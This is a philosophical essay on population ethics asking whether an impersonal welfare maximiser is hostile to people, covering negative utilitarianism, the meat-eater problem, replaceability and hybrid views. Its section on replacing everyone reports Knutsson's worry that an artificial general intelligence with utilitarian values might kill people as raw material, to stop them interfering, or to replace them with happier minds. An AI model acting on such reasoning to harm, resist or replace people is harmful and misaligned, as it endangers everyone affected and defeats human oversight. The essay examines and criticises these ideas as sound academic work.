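Otto's existence improves the outcome on the average and critical-level views. But some theorists give happiness no positive weight, and on that assumption even he makes the outcome worse. On the simplest view of this kind, a person's existence changes the value of an outcome by the suffering they prevent in others, minus the suffering they cause in others, minus their own. Suppose Dora's life contains 20 units of happiness and 15 of suffering, and Otto's contains 60 of happiness and 5 of suffering. Leaving aside their effects on others, Dora's existence lowers the value by 15 and Otto's by 5. To improve the outcome, Dora would have to prevent, on balance, more than 15 units of suffering in others, and Otto more than 5.

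Knutsson (2024) defends a view close to this one. He holds that adding beings never makes things better in itself, that the best possible population has nobody in it, and that no amount of happiness can counterbalance suffering. He draws on several earlier writers, including Clark Wolf, who ranked outcomes by how much misery they contain and used other principles only to break ties. Another, Christoph Fehige, compared a person with no frustrated desires to a barrel full of water. Nothing can make the barrel any fuller, and one frustrated desire is like taking out a glass of water, which leaves it only slightly less full.

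Most philosophers who write about population find this hard to accept. Timothy Sprigge asked in 1968 why we should not favour having more people to enjoy life, provided that life is enjoyable. Johann Frick considers it a serious objection to a theory that it supports anti-natalism, the view that having children is always or usually wrong, because most people find that view implausible. Knutsson answers that its unpopularity is hardly an argument. He may be right, but the view is also difficult to believe when applied to a single life. Otto would presumably think 60 units of happiness well worth 5 of suffering, and it is unclear why anyone should overrule him.

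Under negative utilitarianism, which aims only to avoid pain, judging whole lives does not protect people. If Dora has 6 units of suffering ahead of her, a painless death that nobody mourned would prevent all of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* notes that negative utilitarianism seems to imply that people ought to end their lives, and that this is why anti-natalists largely avoid relying on it.

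The best-known anti-natalist, David Benatar, opposes creating new lives but thinks most existing lives are worth continuing. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Never existing therefore avoids something bad and loses nothing. Elizabeth Harman objects that he uses "good" in two senses. If Dora never exists, the absence of her pain may be good impersonally, but it isn't good for Dora. If Harman is right, Benatar can't use this argument to oppose Dora's existence for her own sake.

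### Meat eaters

On the total view, Dora lowers the aggregate only if her existence reduces others' welfare by more than 5 units. Her diet might do that. According to the EA Forum's *Meat-eater problem*, the first explicit description of this possibility seems to be a 2009 post on Felicifia, an online forum. In *The Meat Eater Problem*, Plant (2022) develops it into an argument about whether people who think animal suffering makes eating factory-farmed meat wrong should still believe that everyone has a duty to pull a drowning stranger out of a pond.

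Plant uses an estimate that farms in the United States raise about 9 billion chickens a year. Chickens raised for meat live for around seven weeks and laying hens for over a year, so together they live about 1.44 billion years, or five for each human inhabitant. He leaves out other animals for simplicity, since chickens account for over 80 per cent of the years that farmed land animals live. If the chickens' lives are bad, a year of a meat eater's life raises total welfare only when it is more than five times as good as a year of a chicken's life is bad.

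Plant thinks someone could reasonably put the ratio at about 1 to 1. Most of his own waking hours feel only mildly good. He cites reports that meat chickens, by contrast, spend the last fifth of their lives in chronic pain, and that by the end 90 per cent cannot walk properly and each has about a square foot of space.

Suppose our ten people live equally long and all eat the typical diet. The table compares a chicken's year with a year in the life of a person whose lifetime welfare is 10, the average.

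| Goodness of a human year : badness of a chicken year | Animal suffering per person | Dora adds | Otto adds | All ten add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 50 | −45 | 5 | −400 |
| 5 : 1 | 10 | −5 | 45 | 0 |
| 10 : 1 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 : 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 52.5 | 75 |

At 5 to 1 the ten people together break even, but nine of them still lower the total, because Otto has most of the human welfare. So if welfare is skewed, the total view can imply that most people's existence makes things worse, even where humanity as a whole does no net harm. The same reasoning applies to people who are already alive. If Dora is drowning and would otherwise eat chicken for another 40 years, her death would prevent the suffering this would cause. Plant concludes that a consequentialist who accepted his figures would be required to leave her in the pond.

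The weakest part of the argument is the ratio, which rests on introspection and on descriptions of farms. Plant knows of no reliable way to compare welfare across species and doubts that there could be one. He replies that anyone who condemns meat because of animal suffering has already made such a comparison. That is a fair reply to the people he is addressing, but someone who is unsure about meat can also be unsure about the comparison.

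For a maximiser, though, uncertainty is not a reason to ignore the animals. A maximiser that gave equal probability to ratios of 1 to 1 and 20 to 1 would expect each person to cause about 26 units of animal suffering, well over twice the average person's welfare.

Plant considers several ways to raise the value of human lives relative to chickens' lives. Friendship, knowledge, autonomy and health might improve a life beyond the happiness they bring. At a ratio of 1 to 1, these goods would together have to be worth four times as much as happiness, and he doubts that they are. One could instead discount the chickens' suffering because of their lower moral status, but the discount would have to be at least 80 per cent, and an impersonal maximiser could not apply one.

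If shops order chickens in batches of 50, most purchases don't change how many birds farmers raise, but each has a 1 in 50 chance of triggering an order for 50 more. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore that farmers raise one more.

A more serious gap is people's effect on wild animals, which Plant leaves out but admits may matter a great deal. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that a larger human population might reduce wild animal suffering. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre blog points out that fields contain far fewer wild animals than forests and that livestock need more farmland, so people worried about wild animals might even have a reason to eat more meat. These effects could outweigh the harm to chickens if life in the wild is mostly bad, but would add to that harm if it is mostly good. Nobody knows which is true, so it is uncertain whether an ordinary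 person raises or lowers total welfare, and by how much.

As it stands, the argument also doesn't apply to most of humanity. Plant's figures are for the United States, where about 95 per cent of people eat meat and 99 per cent of animal products come from factory farms. He considers the conclusion far less plausible in poorer countries, where people eat much less meat.

### Changing what people do

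Dora could also stop eating meat. At a ratio of 1 to 1, her absence would raise the total by 45 units, but giving up meat would raise it by 50, because the total would still include her own welfare of 5 units. A maximiser who holds the total view therefore objects to Dora's diet, and wants her gone only if it cannot remove the harm with less loss of welfare.

Plant doubts that a rescuer could persuade the stranger to give up chicken. Someone just pulled from a pond would probably ignore the request, and a 10 per cent chance of success reduces the expected harm by only 10 per cent. The rescuer could make up for the harm by donating to an animal charity, but the donation doesn't depend on the rescue, so a maximiser would donate and leave the stranger in the water.

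Substitutes such as meat grown from animal cells may one day replace animal farming. But for a 30-year-old who would live another 40 years, Plant calculates that at a ratio of 1 to 1, this would have to happen within 8 years. He argues that killing meat eaters would still be a poor way to help animals, because a person can do little good from prison and public campaigns would achieve more.

All of this assumes an agent with about as much influence as an ordinary passer-by. An agent that could close factory farms, or make a cheap substitute for chicken, could remove the suffering and keep the people. On the total view, it would prefer doing so to the people's absence if their lives were then good on balance and the change did not cost too much. So the meat-eater argument supports premise 2 mainly for agents too weak to change how people eat.

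### Benatar's misanthropic argument

Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, starts from the harm that humans do in general. His first premise is that we have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of pain, suffering and death. His second is that humans are such a species. He concludes that we have a presumptive duty not to create more humans. Good enough reasons can defeat a presumptive duty, but Benatar thinks they very rarely, if ever, defeat this one.

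His evidence for the second premise includes genocides, pollution and the treatment of animals. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reports that people slaughter over 63 billion land animals a year for food, and estimates that a typical meat eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime. To support the first premise, he asks us to imagine that somebody bred an animal species as destructive as humans. We would condemn the breeder. He concludes only that each of us should refrain from having children, and does not say that we should kill anyone.

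An impersonal maximiser could not simply adopt this argument. The number of animals killed does not show how much welfare the world has lost, which also depends on how long and how badly the animals live. On the total view, the maximiser must also subtract the harm from the good in human lives, including those of later generations. Benatar refuses to count benefits to later generations, because those people would not exist if everyone followed the duty. He also doubts that saving two lives makes up for one murder, though for a maximiser it may well.

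In *Nothing Personal*, Smyth objects that Benatar never explains why the suffering caused by the whole species should guide parents deciding whether to have one child. Smyth argues that the child's share of that suffering is insignificant, and that parents have reasons of their own, such as the bonds a birth can create within a family and a community. An impersonal maximiser would count those bonds only as further welfare, but should take the point about the single child seriously. A maximiser needs to know what this child would add, and the record of the species is only rough evidence of that. Parents who could expect to raise a kind vegetarian might accept both of Benatar's premises and have the child anyway. Benatar allows for such exceptions but doubts that parents can know in advance that their child will be one.

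## Replacing people with happier ones

A person who has a good life and harms nobody may still be taking up a place that someone happier could have had. On the total view, this can be enough reason for a maximiser to prefer that the person die and the happier one be born. Replaceability is the claim that creating a new life of equal or greater welfare can fully compensate for the loss of an existing one.

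### From pigs to people

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, finds the idea of replacing one being with another in an argument for eating meat. The essayist Leslie Stephen wrote in the 1890s that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon. If people gave up pork, farmers would breed no pigs, so on Stephen's reasoning, people who eat pork cause a pig's death but also pay for another to be bred.

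Singer thinks that utilitarians who hold the total view must accept, in principle, killing one pig and replacing it with another, provided the animals live pleasantly and nobody could produce more welfare some other way. On the total view, only the amount of welfare matters, so the second pig's welfare counts as much as the first's. Utilitarians could avoid this conclusion by adopting what he calls the prior-existence view, which considers only those who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. The second pig's happiness would then be no reason to kill the first.

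Replaceability is hard to confine to farm animals. Singer imagines parents who have each newborn child cloned, with the clone genetically altered so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's. The clones live happily until someone painlessly kills them for their organs, and selling the organs pays for more clones. Anyone who accepts Stephen's defence of bacon has to accept this too, unless they favour human beings merely for their species. Peped's *Singer’s replaceability argument and euthanasia* (2011) quotes Singer as saying that the total view would make it right to kill a baby with haemophilia if this led to the birth of a happier one and had no bad effects on others.

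Singer himself doesn't think that self-aware people are replaceable. He argues that they have plans and want to go on living, so their deaths frustrate desires that a newcomer's happiness cannot satisfy. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh someone's desire to live, newly created preferences should be able to outweigh it too. Singer replies that creating a preference and then satisfying it isn't good in itself, just as we don't make ourselves thirsty because there is plenty of water to drink. He suggests thinking of each unsatisfied preference as a debit, which satisfying it merely cancels.

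But everyone dies with some desires unsatisfied, so on this model even the best life leaves a small debit, and it would have been better if nobody had ever been born. To avoid that, Singer adds a second kind of value, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences and makes a world full of rich lives better than an empty one. He admits it isn't easy to see what to do when the two kinds conflict. The philosopher Leslie Francis pointed out that a utilitarian can let a large enough credit outweigh a debit. In a reply on the National Humanities Center's website (2011), Singer accepted that his argument shows only that an equally good new life doesn't make up for killing someone, not that a much better one never could.

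### Thirty units against thirty-five

Suppose Dora has 30 units of welfare ahead of her. An agent could kill her painlessly in her sleep and create Hana, whose life would contain 35 units. Dora's friends would lose 3 units to grief. Total welfare would rise by 35 − 30 − 3 = 2 units, so a maximiser who holds the total view would prefer the replacement.

If the friends' grief came to 6 units instead, the total would fall by 1 and Dora would be safe. But her safety would depend on how much other people would miss her, so a person with no friends would be less safe.

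Replacing Dora is harder to justify on the other impersonal views, at least when they judge whole lives, because she still counts after her death and Hana adds one more person to the count. On the critical-level view, the replacement changes the total value by 2 − α, which is a loss whenever α is above 2. On the average view, the extra 2 units are spread over one more person, so the average rises only if it was already below 2.

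Even on the total view, the maximiser would rather keep Dora alive if it could. If there were room for both women, their welfare would total 65 units, compared with 32 after the replacement. If there were room for only one, but the maximiser could add 4 units to Dora's future, the total would be 34, which is also better than replacing her. The maximiser kills her only if she and Hana compete for the same place and it cannot improve Dora's life by more than 2 units.

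### What can be described and what can be done

This works even if Dora is happy. If she had 300 units ahead of her, we can imagine a successor with 310. Unless her life is already as good as a life can be, a happier person is always possible. In this sense, nearly everyone is replaceable on the total view.

Premise 2 of the argument for hostility concerns available outcomes, so describing a happier replacement is not enough to support it. At present, nobody can create a person who is sure to have 35 units of welfare. If Hana had an even chance of 35 or 20, her expected welfare would be 27.5, and replacing Dora with her would lower the expected total by 5.5. Killing people also frightens the survivors. Most importantly, a couple who want a child can usually have one while Dora is alive, and the maximiser then has no reason to kill her.

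These obstacles are practical, and more powerful agents might overcome them. An agent that replaced people on a large enough scale could even avoid causing grief, because painlessly killing Dora and everyone who knew her would leave nobody to grieve. If each victim had 30 units of welfare ahead and each successor 35, the total would then rise by 5 units per person instead of 2.

### Replacing everyone

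In *The world destruction argument* (2019), Simon Knutsson considers cases where everyone is replaced. The title refers to an old objection to negative utilitarianism, which Ingemar Hedenius made in Swedish in 1955 and R. N. Smart made in English in 1958. The objection is that the theory implies that someone who could painlessly kill everyone should do so, because this would end all suffering. Many people who find this decisive are sympathetic to traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight. Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarianism faces objections at least as strong.

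In one of Knutsson's cases, "Suboptimal Earth", someone can kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth, and replace them with genetically modified creatures, brains in vats or sentient machines. This would increase total future welfare, though perhaps only slightly. In "Suboptimal Paradise", the people who would be killed live in a world without suffering, and their replacements would have slightly more total welfare. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing is right in both cases. Dale Jamieson described a similar argument in 1984, but according to Knutsson, academic philosophers have barely mentioned it since.

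Some utilitarians might accept the conclusion. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly of a future in which wiser and happier beings take our place, and every light in the night sky is "a blissful robot". Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may be thinking of a gradual and peaceful change. That would make a great difference, because if people lived out their lives and had better-off successors instead of ordinary children, nobody alive would have to lose anything.

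Knutsson also compares reasons for killing. People most readily excuse killing that prevents something worse, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to commit murder. Creating extra happiness does not seem a comparable excuse. This point is strongest in Suboptimal Paradise, where there is no suffering to prevent. In Suboptimal Earth, a traditional utilitarian could add that the replacement would end much misery, if the new beings suffered less than we do.

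### Cooperation and a small share

A common reply is that killing everyone would never be the best option in practice. Carl Shulman, who does not call himself a utilitarian, thinks utilitarians have good reason to make a binding commitment not to disregard everyone else's interests. People with different values can gain more by trading than by fighting, and nobody will trade with an agent who plans to kill them when possible. He adds that sparing existing people would mean giving up very little, since the universe has billions of galaxies, and that refusing to leave them even one would be absurdly single-minded and overconfident.

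Knutsson accepts that both kinds of utilitarian have strong tactical reasons to compromise, but he asks about a dictator so powerful that other people's wishes no longer matter tactically. Shulman answers that such a dictator might still have reason to hold back. They might be living in a simulation designed to test their behaviour, for example, or their choice might be evidence of what dictators with other ideologies do on other planets. Shulman grants that if none of this applied, the dictator would commit atrocities, and he concludes that the rest of us should prevent such a person from gaining that much power.

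That is sensible advice, but it treats the maximiser as a danger to guard against. The small share doesn't change this, because a maximiser would take humanity's galaxy for the same reason it would take the last 0.01 per cent of resources.

Ordinary doubt about the facts would not make the maximiser leave people a share either. Suppose each galaxy could support 1 unit of human welfare or 100 units in new minds, but there is a 50 per cent chance that the new minds would feel nothing. Their expected welfare is still 50 units per galaxy, so an agent that maximises expected welfare would give them every galaxy.

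Utilitarians can also say that people do more good by developing firm dispositions against killing than by calculating case by case. Knutsson replies that this leaves the standard of right action unchanged, so killing everyone would still be right whenever it produced the most welfare. The best dispositions may also differ from person to person. If killing everyone would sometimes be right, it might be best for at least a president or dictator to be prepared to do it.

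It is less clear whether the opportunity will ever arise. Knutsson thinks nuclear war would probably not kill everyone and that killing everyone with pathogens would be extremely difficult. He takes artificial general intelligence more seriously, partly because it could also create the replacements. A system with utilitarian values might use people as raw material, or kill them to stop them interfering. He finds it plausible that a careful, peaceful approach would be best by utilitarian standards, since a failed attempt to replace people could prevent vast amounts of future welfare. But an agent confident enough of success might still try.

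### Wishing that someone else had been born

Most people accept something like replaceability when nobody has to die. Singer retells Derek Parfit's thought experiment about two women. One is three months pregnant, and her child will have a disability unless she takes a harmless pill. The disability would make the child's life significantly worse but still well worth living. The other woman is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have the same disability, but if she waits three months, she will have a child without it.

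Suppose neither woman takes the trouble. Their choices seem equally wrong, but only the first woman's child can complain that she would have been better off otherwise. The second woman can tell her child, "If I had waited, you would never have existed." The second woman's choice seems wrong even though it is hard to find anyone it was worse for, which is known as the non-identity problem.

Singer finds the same structure in climate policy. If we keep burning fossil fuels, people in later centuries will have worse lives than people would have had under a sustainable policy. But the policy also affects who is born, so to condemn burning fossil fuels, we have to compare the people who will exist with others who might have existed instead. Francis points out that if possible people count when we consider the climate, it is not obvious why they should stop counting when their existence requires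 killing someone.

Caspar Hare tries to explain the second woman's mistake without appealing to impersonal value. He suggests that she made things worse for "her child", whoever that turned out to be (discussed in Harney 2023, *The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare*), which seems to capture what a considerate parent has in mind before conception. Harney objects that such views don't account for the difference between harming a particular person and merely having a worse-off person instead of a better-off one. That difference matters a great deal after the birth. Killing the child and having a healthier one might also make things better for "her child" in Hare's sense, but no considerate parent would think of doing it.

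Regretting that someone was born instead of a happier person is also different from wanting to replace them now, even for a maximiser who holds the total view. In regretting the birth, the maximiser compares two whole lives, but in planning to kill and replace the person, they compare the rest of one life with the whole of another.

| | Ed | Faye |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime welfare if left alone | 80 | 50 |
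| Welfare still ahead | 20 | 40 |
| Lifetime welfare of the person who could have been born instead | 70 | 60 |
| Lifetime welfare of a successor who could be created now | 50 | 35 |

Leaving aside effects on others, the maximiser is glad that Ed was born, but would replace him now because that would gain 30 units. It wishes that someone else had been born instead of Faye, but wants her to live, because replacing her now would lose 5. Parfit's example therefore supports giving some weight to the welfare of possible people, but doesn't show that anyone who wishes the second woman had waited must want her child dead. The maximiser's attitude to Ed is still disturbing, because the long and excellent life he has had gives him no protection against being replaced.

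### Love that does not look for the best

The philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams approached the choice between possible people through theology. Many have thought that a perfectly good God would have to create the best possible world. In *Must God Create the Best?*, Adams (1972) agrees that this follows from utilitarian standards but denies that it follows from Judeo-Christian ethics.

Adams imagines that God creates a world whose inhabitants would not exist in the best possible world. None of them is so miserable that never existing would have been better, and each is at least as happy as in any other world where they could have existed. They have no grounds for complaint, and neither do the more excellent beings whom God did not create, since Adams holds that a merely possible being cannot be wronged or treated unkindly.

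Adams also denies that such a choice would reveal a defect in God's character. It could come from grace, which he defines as a disposition to love that doesn't depend on the loved person's merit. A gracious person sees what is valuable in someone and doesn't worry whether they might have found more of it in somebody else.

The most persuasive objection Adams had met concerns a couple who want a child with a severe intellectual disability, so they take a drug that ensures they will conceive one. They love the child, who is happy on the whole. Adams agrees that they acted wrongly but denies that they wronged the child, who could not have existed otherwise. He also rejects the principle that it is wrong to create a less excellent being than one could have created. He thinks people may breed goldfish when they could have bred dogs, and parents may refuse a drug that would give them a child of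 superhuman intelligence. He prefers a narrower principle against deliberately having children with notably less mental or physical capacity than normal human beings, and bases it on God's purposes for human life. Readers who do not share his theology would need another basis for it.

If Adams is right about merely possible beings, an agent that creates Hana instead of Dora has not been unkind to Dora, which helps the maximiser. But once Dora exists, his account of grace counts against the maximiser, because someone who loved her with such grace would not keep comparing her with people who might take her place. Grace can't by itself explain why killing her would be wrong, though, since Adams was writing about whom to create.

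### Keeping what we have

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias toward keeping existing things that are valuable, even when something more valuable could replace them. We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to us, and not only for the amount of value in it. He also suggests that we should accept some things as given. The bias isn't absolute, so a large enough improvement could justify a replacement (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Finding Oneself in the Other*).

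One of Cohen's examples is a fine statue that someone destroys to make a slightly better one. He thinks that if they do this happily, they have treated the first statue as a mere vessel of aesthetic value. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees that we should care about the statue as well as its value, but doubts that this alone gives us a reason to keep it. A pleasant sensation, for example, is good in itself, yet we have no reason to prolong it if we could have a better one instead.

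Samuel Scheffler's alternative is that we have reason to preserve valuable things because we value them and have become attached to them. This explains why we don't cling to passing sensations. But if it were the only reason to keep people alive, the reason to keep Dora alive would depend on who cares about her, much as it did in the calculation of grief. Nebel therefore proposes a version that covers beings for whom things can be good or bad, based on concern for their good. The reason to preserve Dora is then stronger than the reason to preserve a statue, because only Dora has a good of her own.

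Sass argues in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* that consequentialists can accommodate some of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's historical significance as valuable for its own sake. A replacement would then have to make up for the loss of that significance. An impersonal welfare maximiser cannot value historical significance in this way, because only welfare counts towards the total they maximise.

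### Extra weight for people who exist

A hybrid view keeps the impersonal reason to create happy people and adds person-directed reasons, which are reasons to help or spare particular people for their own sakes. Crisp supports the impersonal part with a case in which the last person on Earth is about to die and can, without sacrificing anything, cause 10¹⁶ people to live very happily over many later generations. Many of us think there is a strong reason to do this, even though doing nothing would wrong nobody. Crisp regards impersonal beneficence as one duty among several, compatible with special duties to people who do or will exist.

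Richard Yetter Chappell defends a hybrid of this kind because he thinks total utilitarianism risks erasing the distinction between killing someone and failing to create someone. He holds that we have both impersonal and person-directed reasons to save a child's life, but only weaker, impersonal reasons to create another child. He has suggested, very tentatively, that creating a life might matter about half as much as saving one.

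Suppose an agent therefore counts gains and losses to existing people twice and the welfare of new people once. Replacing Dora now means a weighted loss of 60 for her future and 6 for her friends' grief, and Hana adds only 35, so the agent will not do it. Much less extra weight would also protect Dora, because existing people would lose 33 units before weighting, and adding about 6 per cent is enough to outweigh Hana's 35.

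But the agent would still replace Dora with someone who would have more than 66 units, or with two people who would have 35 each. A larger bonus would raise this threshold but not remove it, and the welfare of super-beneficiaries might exceed almost any finite threshold.

The protection is weaker still when an agent can replace everyone. Suppose the people alive now have 100 units of welfare ahead of them, and later generations would have 10,000. Those generations would never exist if the agent replaced everyone now, so their welfare counts only once. Sparing humanity is then worth 200 + 10,000 = 10,200. A replacement population with 10,201 units would be preferable, although it would have only about 1 per cent more welfare than the 10,100 units humanity would actually enjoy. Chappell stresses that weak reasons to create people can add up to overwhelmingly strong ones, and uses this to argue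 for preventing human extinction, but adding up reasons in the same way could favour replacing humanity.

On the hybrid view, the agent therefore no longer opposes Dora overall in cases like Hana's. It still has an impersonal reason to replace her, though, and its opposition returns if the successor is happy enough. Even then, its attitude has changed, because it has a reason to spare Dora for her own sake and can regret losing her while thinking the replacement is best. But an agent that gives her this extra weight is no longer an impersonal maximiser.

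A side constraint against killing would stop the agent from acting on a preference for replacing Dora. To remove that preference in every case, the agent would have to give existing people's welfare absolute priority over the welfare of people who might be created. It would then have to approve of burning fossil fuels to make life slightly easier now, however much worse this made the lives of people in later centuries.

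## Whether each person matters for their own sake

Giving extra weight to existing people protects Dora in some cases because it changes which outcomes the agent prefers. Another reply to the charge of hostility leaves those preferences unchanged. Two agents can rank every outcome by total welfare and still care about different things. Suppose Connie's only basic desire is for total welfare to be as large as possible, while Paula has a separate, equally strong desire for each person, including Dora and Ed, to do well. They will always agree about what to do. But if only Connie's attitude is hostile, premise 3 of the argument for hostility is false as it stands, because Paula prefers the same outcomes without being hostile to the people who lose.

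### Separate lives

Critics often say that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. Most of us accept a loss now for a larger gain later in our own lives. John Rawls thought that utilitarians extend this way of choosing to a whole society, as though everyone in it were one person, and so fail to "take seriously the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick added that a person used for someone else's benefit has only one life and gets nothing back for the sacrifice.

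*The Separateness of Persons Objection* replies that the people in need also have only one life each. A utilitarian who takes 6 units from Dora to give Ed 9 accepts that they are different people and denies only that Dora can veto every trade-off that makes her worse off. Most people accept taxing the rich to help the poor, which also imposes losses without compensating those who bear them. The utilitarian R. M. Hare argued that to care about someone is to seek their good. If so, caring equally about everyone means giving their interests equal weight, as utilitarians do.

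Adding up small benefits can even be better for every individual. Derek Parfit imagined a community of just over a million people that must choose between giving one member an extra year of life and giving each of the others an extra minute. If the community faces this choice once for each member and always picks the minutes, everyone gains about two years, since a year contains only about half a million minutes. Always picking the year, which seems the obvious choice, would give everyone only one year. If the choice arises only once, however, the person who misses out on the year gains no extra time.

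In *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell argues that only views that add up harms fully respect the separateness of persons. On such views, five people being tortured to death is five times as bad as one. A view that treated the two cases as equally bad would give the other four victims no weight of their own.

### One desire for each person

These replies defend adding up welfare, which Connie and Paula both do. Singer's receptacle image is more awkward for Connie. He wrote that, on the total view, sentient beings seem to be like vessels holding something valuable, and it doesn't matter if one breaks as long as its contents can be moved to another without spilling.

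In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell takes seriously a version of this objection in which Connie has two poison victims pleading with her and enough antivenom for one. Saving either would add the same amount of welfare, so she feels completely indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell agrees with the critics that she is making a deep moral mistake. She treats the victims as interchangeable means to a large total, much as we treat banknotes as interchangeable because we want them only for what they can buy.

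Chappell denies that a utilitarian has to think like this. He calls Connie's view token-monistic utilitarianism, because it gives basic value to only one thing, aggregate welfare. On the token-pluralistic version, which Paula holds, Dora's welfare and Ed's welfare are distinct goods of equal weight. Paula would be torn between saving Dora and saving Ed, and she would regret the death of the one she didn't save, for that person's sake.

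Seth Lazar calls Connie's attitude a straw man. In his view, aggregate welfare just is everyone's welfare taken together, so nobody could value the whole for its own sake and its parts only as means. Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, answers that a part can be a means to a whole by helping to make it up. He has no preference between a massage for his left foot and an equally pleasant one for his right, because he wants that kind of pleasure in general. Connie regards people much as Chappell regards his feet. Chappell seems right that this attitude is possible, whether or not any utilitarian has ever held it.

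| Situation | What both agents do | Connie | Paula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dose, which would help Dora and Ed equally | Save either | Indifferent | Torn |
| Dora can lose 6 units so that three others gain 3 each | Make the transfer | Pleased with the net 3 | Glad for the three, sorry for Dora |
| A second dose turns up | Use it | Pleased that the total rises | Pleased for the second patient |
| Someone else saves Ed just before Connie or Paula can save Dora, using the only dose | Accept it | Nothing important has changed | One wish has come true and another has not |

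Earlier, a triage doctor's readiness to use a second dose helped to show that she was not hostile to the patient she passed over. Connie would use a second dose just as quickly. That shows that she bears the patient no ill will, but not that she cares about the patient for the patient's own sake.

Paula will still let Dora lose 6 units for a net gain of a tenth of a unit, and people who wish someone well don't usually sacrifice them for so little. Chappell replies that an agent can fully appreciate two values and still let a tiny difference decide between them. An art lover might smother a fire with one painting to save five others. If she valued every painting for itself, she would regret losing that one, even though she could compare its value exactly with that of the others. By contrast, someone who invests $5 to earn $10 has nothing to regret. The small margin is therefore weaker evidence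 of hostility than it first seemed, though it still gives Dora good reason to worry.

### Good for the world, or good for Dora

It also matters why Paula wants Dora to do well. Chappell describes a utilitarian who sees Bob in agony and thinks only that she could remove some agony. Helping Bob is a side effect. If a certain pain turned out to be good for Bob in itself, someone who cared about him could no longer cite his good as a reason to remove it. The utilitarian, if convinced of the same thing, would still try to remove the pain, because she was never aiming at what was good for him.

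Tom Regan charged classical utilitarians with valuing individuals only as receptacles of pleasure. Wilson (2006) replies in *Respect of Utilitarianism* that pleasures are states of individuals, so to value someone's pleasure is to value that individual. This inference is too quick, because the utilitarian at Bob's bedside values states of Bob's and would still remove a pain that she thought was good for him.

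Bader sorts theories by whether they recognise impersonal good, personal good or both.

| Kind of theory | Good it recognises | Moral reason to want Dora to be happy |
|---|---|---|
| Monistic impersonal | Impersonal only | It makes the world better |
| Ordinary hybrid | Both, but only impersonal good has moral significance | It makes the world better |
| Hybrid that gives both moral significance | Both | It makes the world better, and it is good for Dora |
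| Person-affecting | Personal only | It is good for Dora |

Bader thinks that the ordinary hybrid hardly improves on the monistic theory, because its supporters recognise that happiness is good for the person who has it but still value it for the sake of the world. The same complaint applies to prioritarians, who on his account also value happiness for the sake of the world and merely convert it into impersonal good at a different rate. If a theory instead gives moral significance to both personal and impersonal good, Bader objects that it counts Dora's happiness twice and has no common unit for adding the two kinds of good.

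Chappell's utilitarian holds that happiness is good because it is good for the person who has it. Bader rejects this too, arguing that creating a happy person can improve the world without being better for anyone, so impersonal good can't always come from personal good. Even where it does, he thinks that someone who cares about impersonal good cares about the wrong thing, because we should care about people.

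This last point does not seem to apply to Paula when the population is fixed. She wants Dora to do well and has no further desire for a better world that this would serve. Bader thinks we can add up personal good across people without an impersonal standpoint. He proposes a "plural point of view", from which the goodness of an outcome is how good it is for its members taken together. (Steuwer, in *One by one*, instead takes separateness to require considering each person's point of view separately, and is sceptical of aggregation.) Bader's preferred theory therefore ranks outcomes with the same number of people by total welfare, as Connie and Paula do. It would rank giving Victor 80 of the 100 units above equal shares. Bader sets aside the question of what we may do to people, so he need not approve of forcing the division on Victor's neighbours. But if his theory shows adequate concern for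 people, then a theory can show such concern and still prefer an outcome in which 99 out of 100 people lose.

Paula's defence works less well for the other impersonal views when the number of people can vary. An agent with the critical-level view could prefer that Dora not exist, as in the group of ten with Otto. A desire for her welfare can't explain that preference, since her life was good for her. The agent would also need a desire not to have people below the critical level. Bader borrows Parfit's image of welfare as milk in bottles and says that, to a critical-level theorist, the bottles leak. The theorist wants fewer bottles, but still cares only about the milk. A maximiser with the average view needs a similar extra desire.

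### People who do not yet exist

Paula can't have a separate desire for the welfare of someone she has never heard of. Chappell suggests that she instead have a general desire for the welfare of everyone she doesn't know, excluding those she already cares about so that they aren't counted twice. This general desire stands in for the separate desires she would have if she knew more. That seems acceptable, as no one can think individually about eight billion people. *The Alienation Objection*, another chapter of Utilitarianism.net, likewise treats "overall well-being" as shorthand for a vast number of desires, one for each individual.

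Before a couple conceive, there is usually no particular person, known or unknown, for Paula to think about, and if they never conceive, there never will be. Chappell accepts that her concern for merely possible people must therefore be in a sense impersonal. He thinks she can still avoid Connie's attitude by wanting Bill to have a happy child and, separately, wanting Max to have one. If only Bill has one, she can regret the absence of Max's child, though perhaps only "for the sake of the world".

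He admits that this is harder to believe of the hundredth child born in 2500, but adds that if possible people are interchangeable, every moral theory has to accommodate that. Perhaps so, but a theory can treat possible people as interchangeable without letting their welfare outweigh that of people who exist.

Suppose an agent can either give 4 units of welfare to Jane, who already exists, or make a future life 5 units better. In the first version of the case, the future person is Jim whatever the agent chooses. In the second, choosing the future benefit means that a different, happier person exists instead of Jim. Michael Otsuka thinks helping Jane is easier to justify in the second version, because Jim would not otherwise have existed and so has no complaint. Chappell accepts that the versions differ morally but denies that they must call for different acts. If Jane stood to gain 6 units,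 Paula would help her in both versions, but would have something to regret for Jim's sake only in the first.

That does little for Jane when her gain is 4. Paula passes her over in both versions, and in the second, nobody would have been worse off if Jane had got the benefit. When Paula takes something from Dora to help Ed, she can at least tell Dora that Ed benefits. Unless she gives extra weight to people who exist, she can tell Jane only that the world will contain more welfare. The charge that a maximiser subordinates people to the total is hard to answer here, even if the maximiser regrets Jane's loss.

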